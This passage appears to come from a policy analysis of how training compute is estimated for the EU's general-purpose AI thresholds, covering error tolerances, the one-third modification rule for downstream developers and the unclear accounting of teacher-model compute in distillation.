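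The difference between 9.7 × 10^24 and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP probably matters little for public safety. The stronger reason for precision is fairness between companies. Without it, two developers that used the same amount of training compute may have different duties because one chose a more favourable method. A regulator can also hardly fine a company for failing to recognise that it had crossed a threshold when the regulator's own guidelines allow estimates to be off by 30%.

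A tenfold error tolerance is much harder to justify by pointing to growth in training compute. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months. An error of that size could keep a model out of supervision for the entire time it is among the most advanced on the market.

Precision also matters for companies that modify other developers' models. According to the European Commission, a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose a company uses 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The share is 31%, so the company doesn't take on those duties. If it underestimated the original model's compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it would calculate a share of 35% and wrongly conclude that it had become a provider.

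Using the same method for both figures can keep a shared error from affecting their ratio. If a hardware-based estimate assumes 50% utilisation for both training runs when the chips achieved 40%, both figures are 25% too high but their ratio is correct. If only one figure has this error, the ratio is wrong.

In many cases, clearer definitions would improve accuracy more than better meters would. The Commission does not say whether a teacher model's forward passes count when another model learns from it. For each token, training the student takes six operations per student parameter, and running a teacher ten times as large adds another 20. One developer could therefore report 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another 2.6 × 10^25 for identical training runs, even if both had perfect counters.
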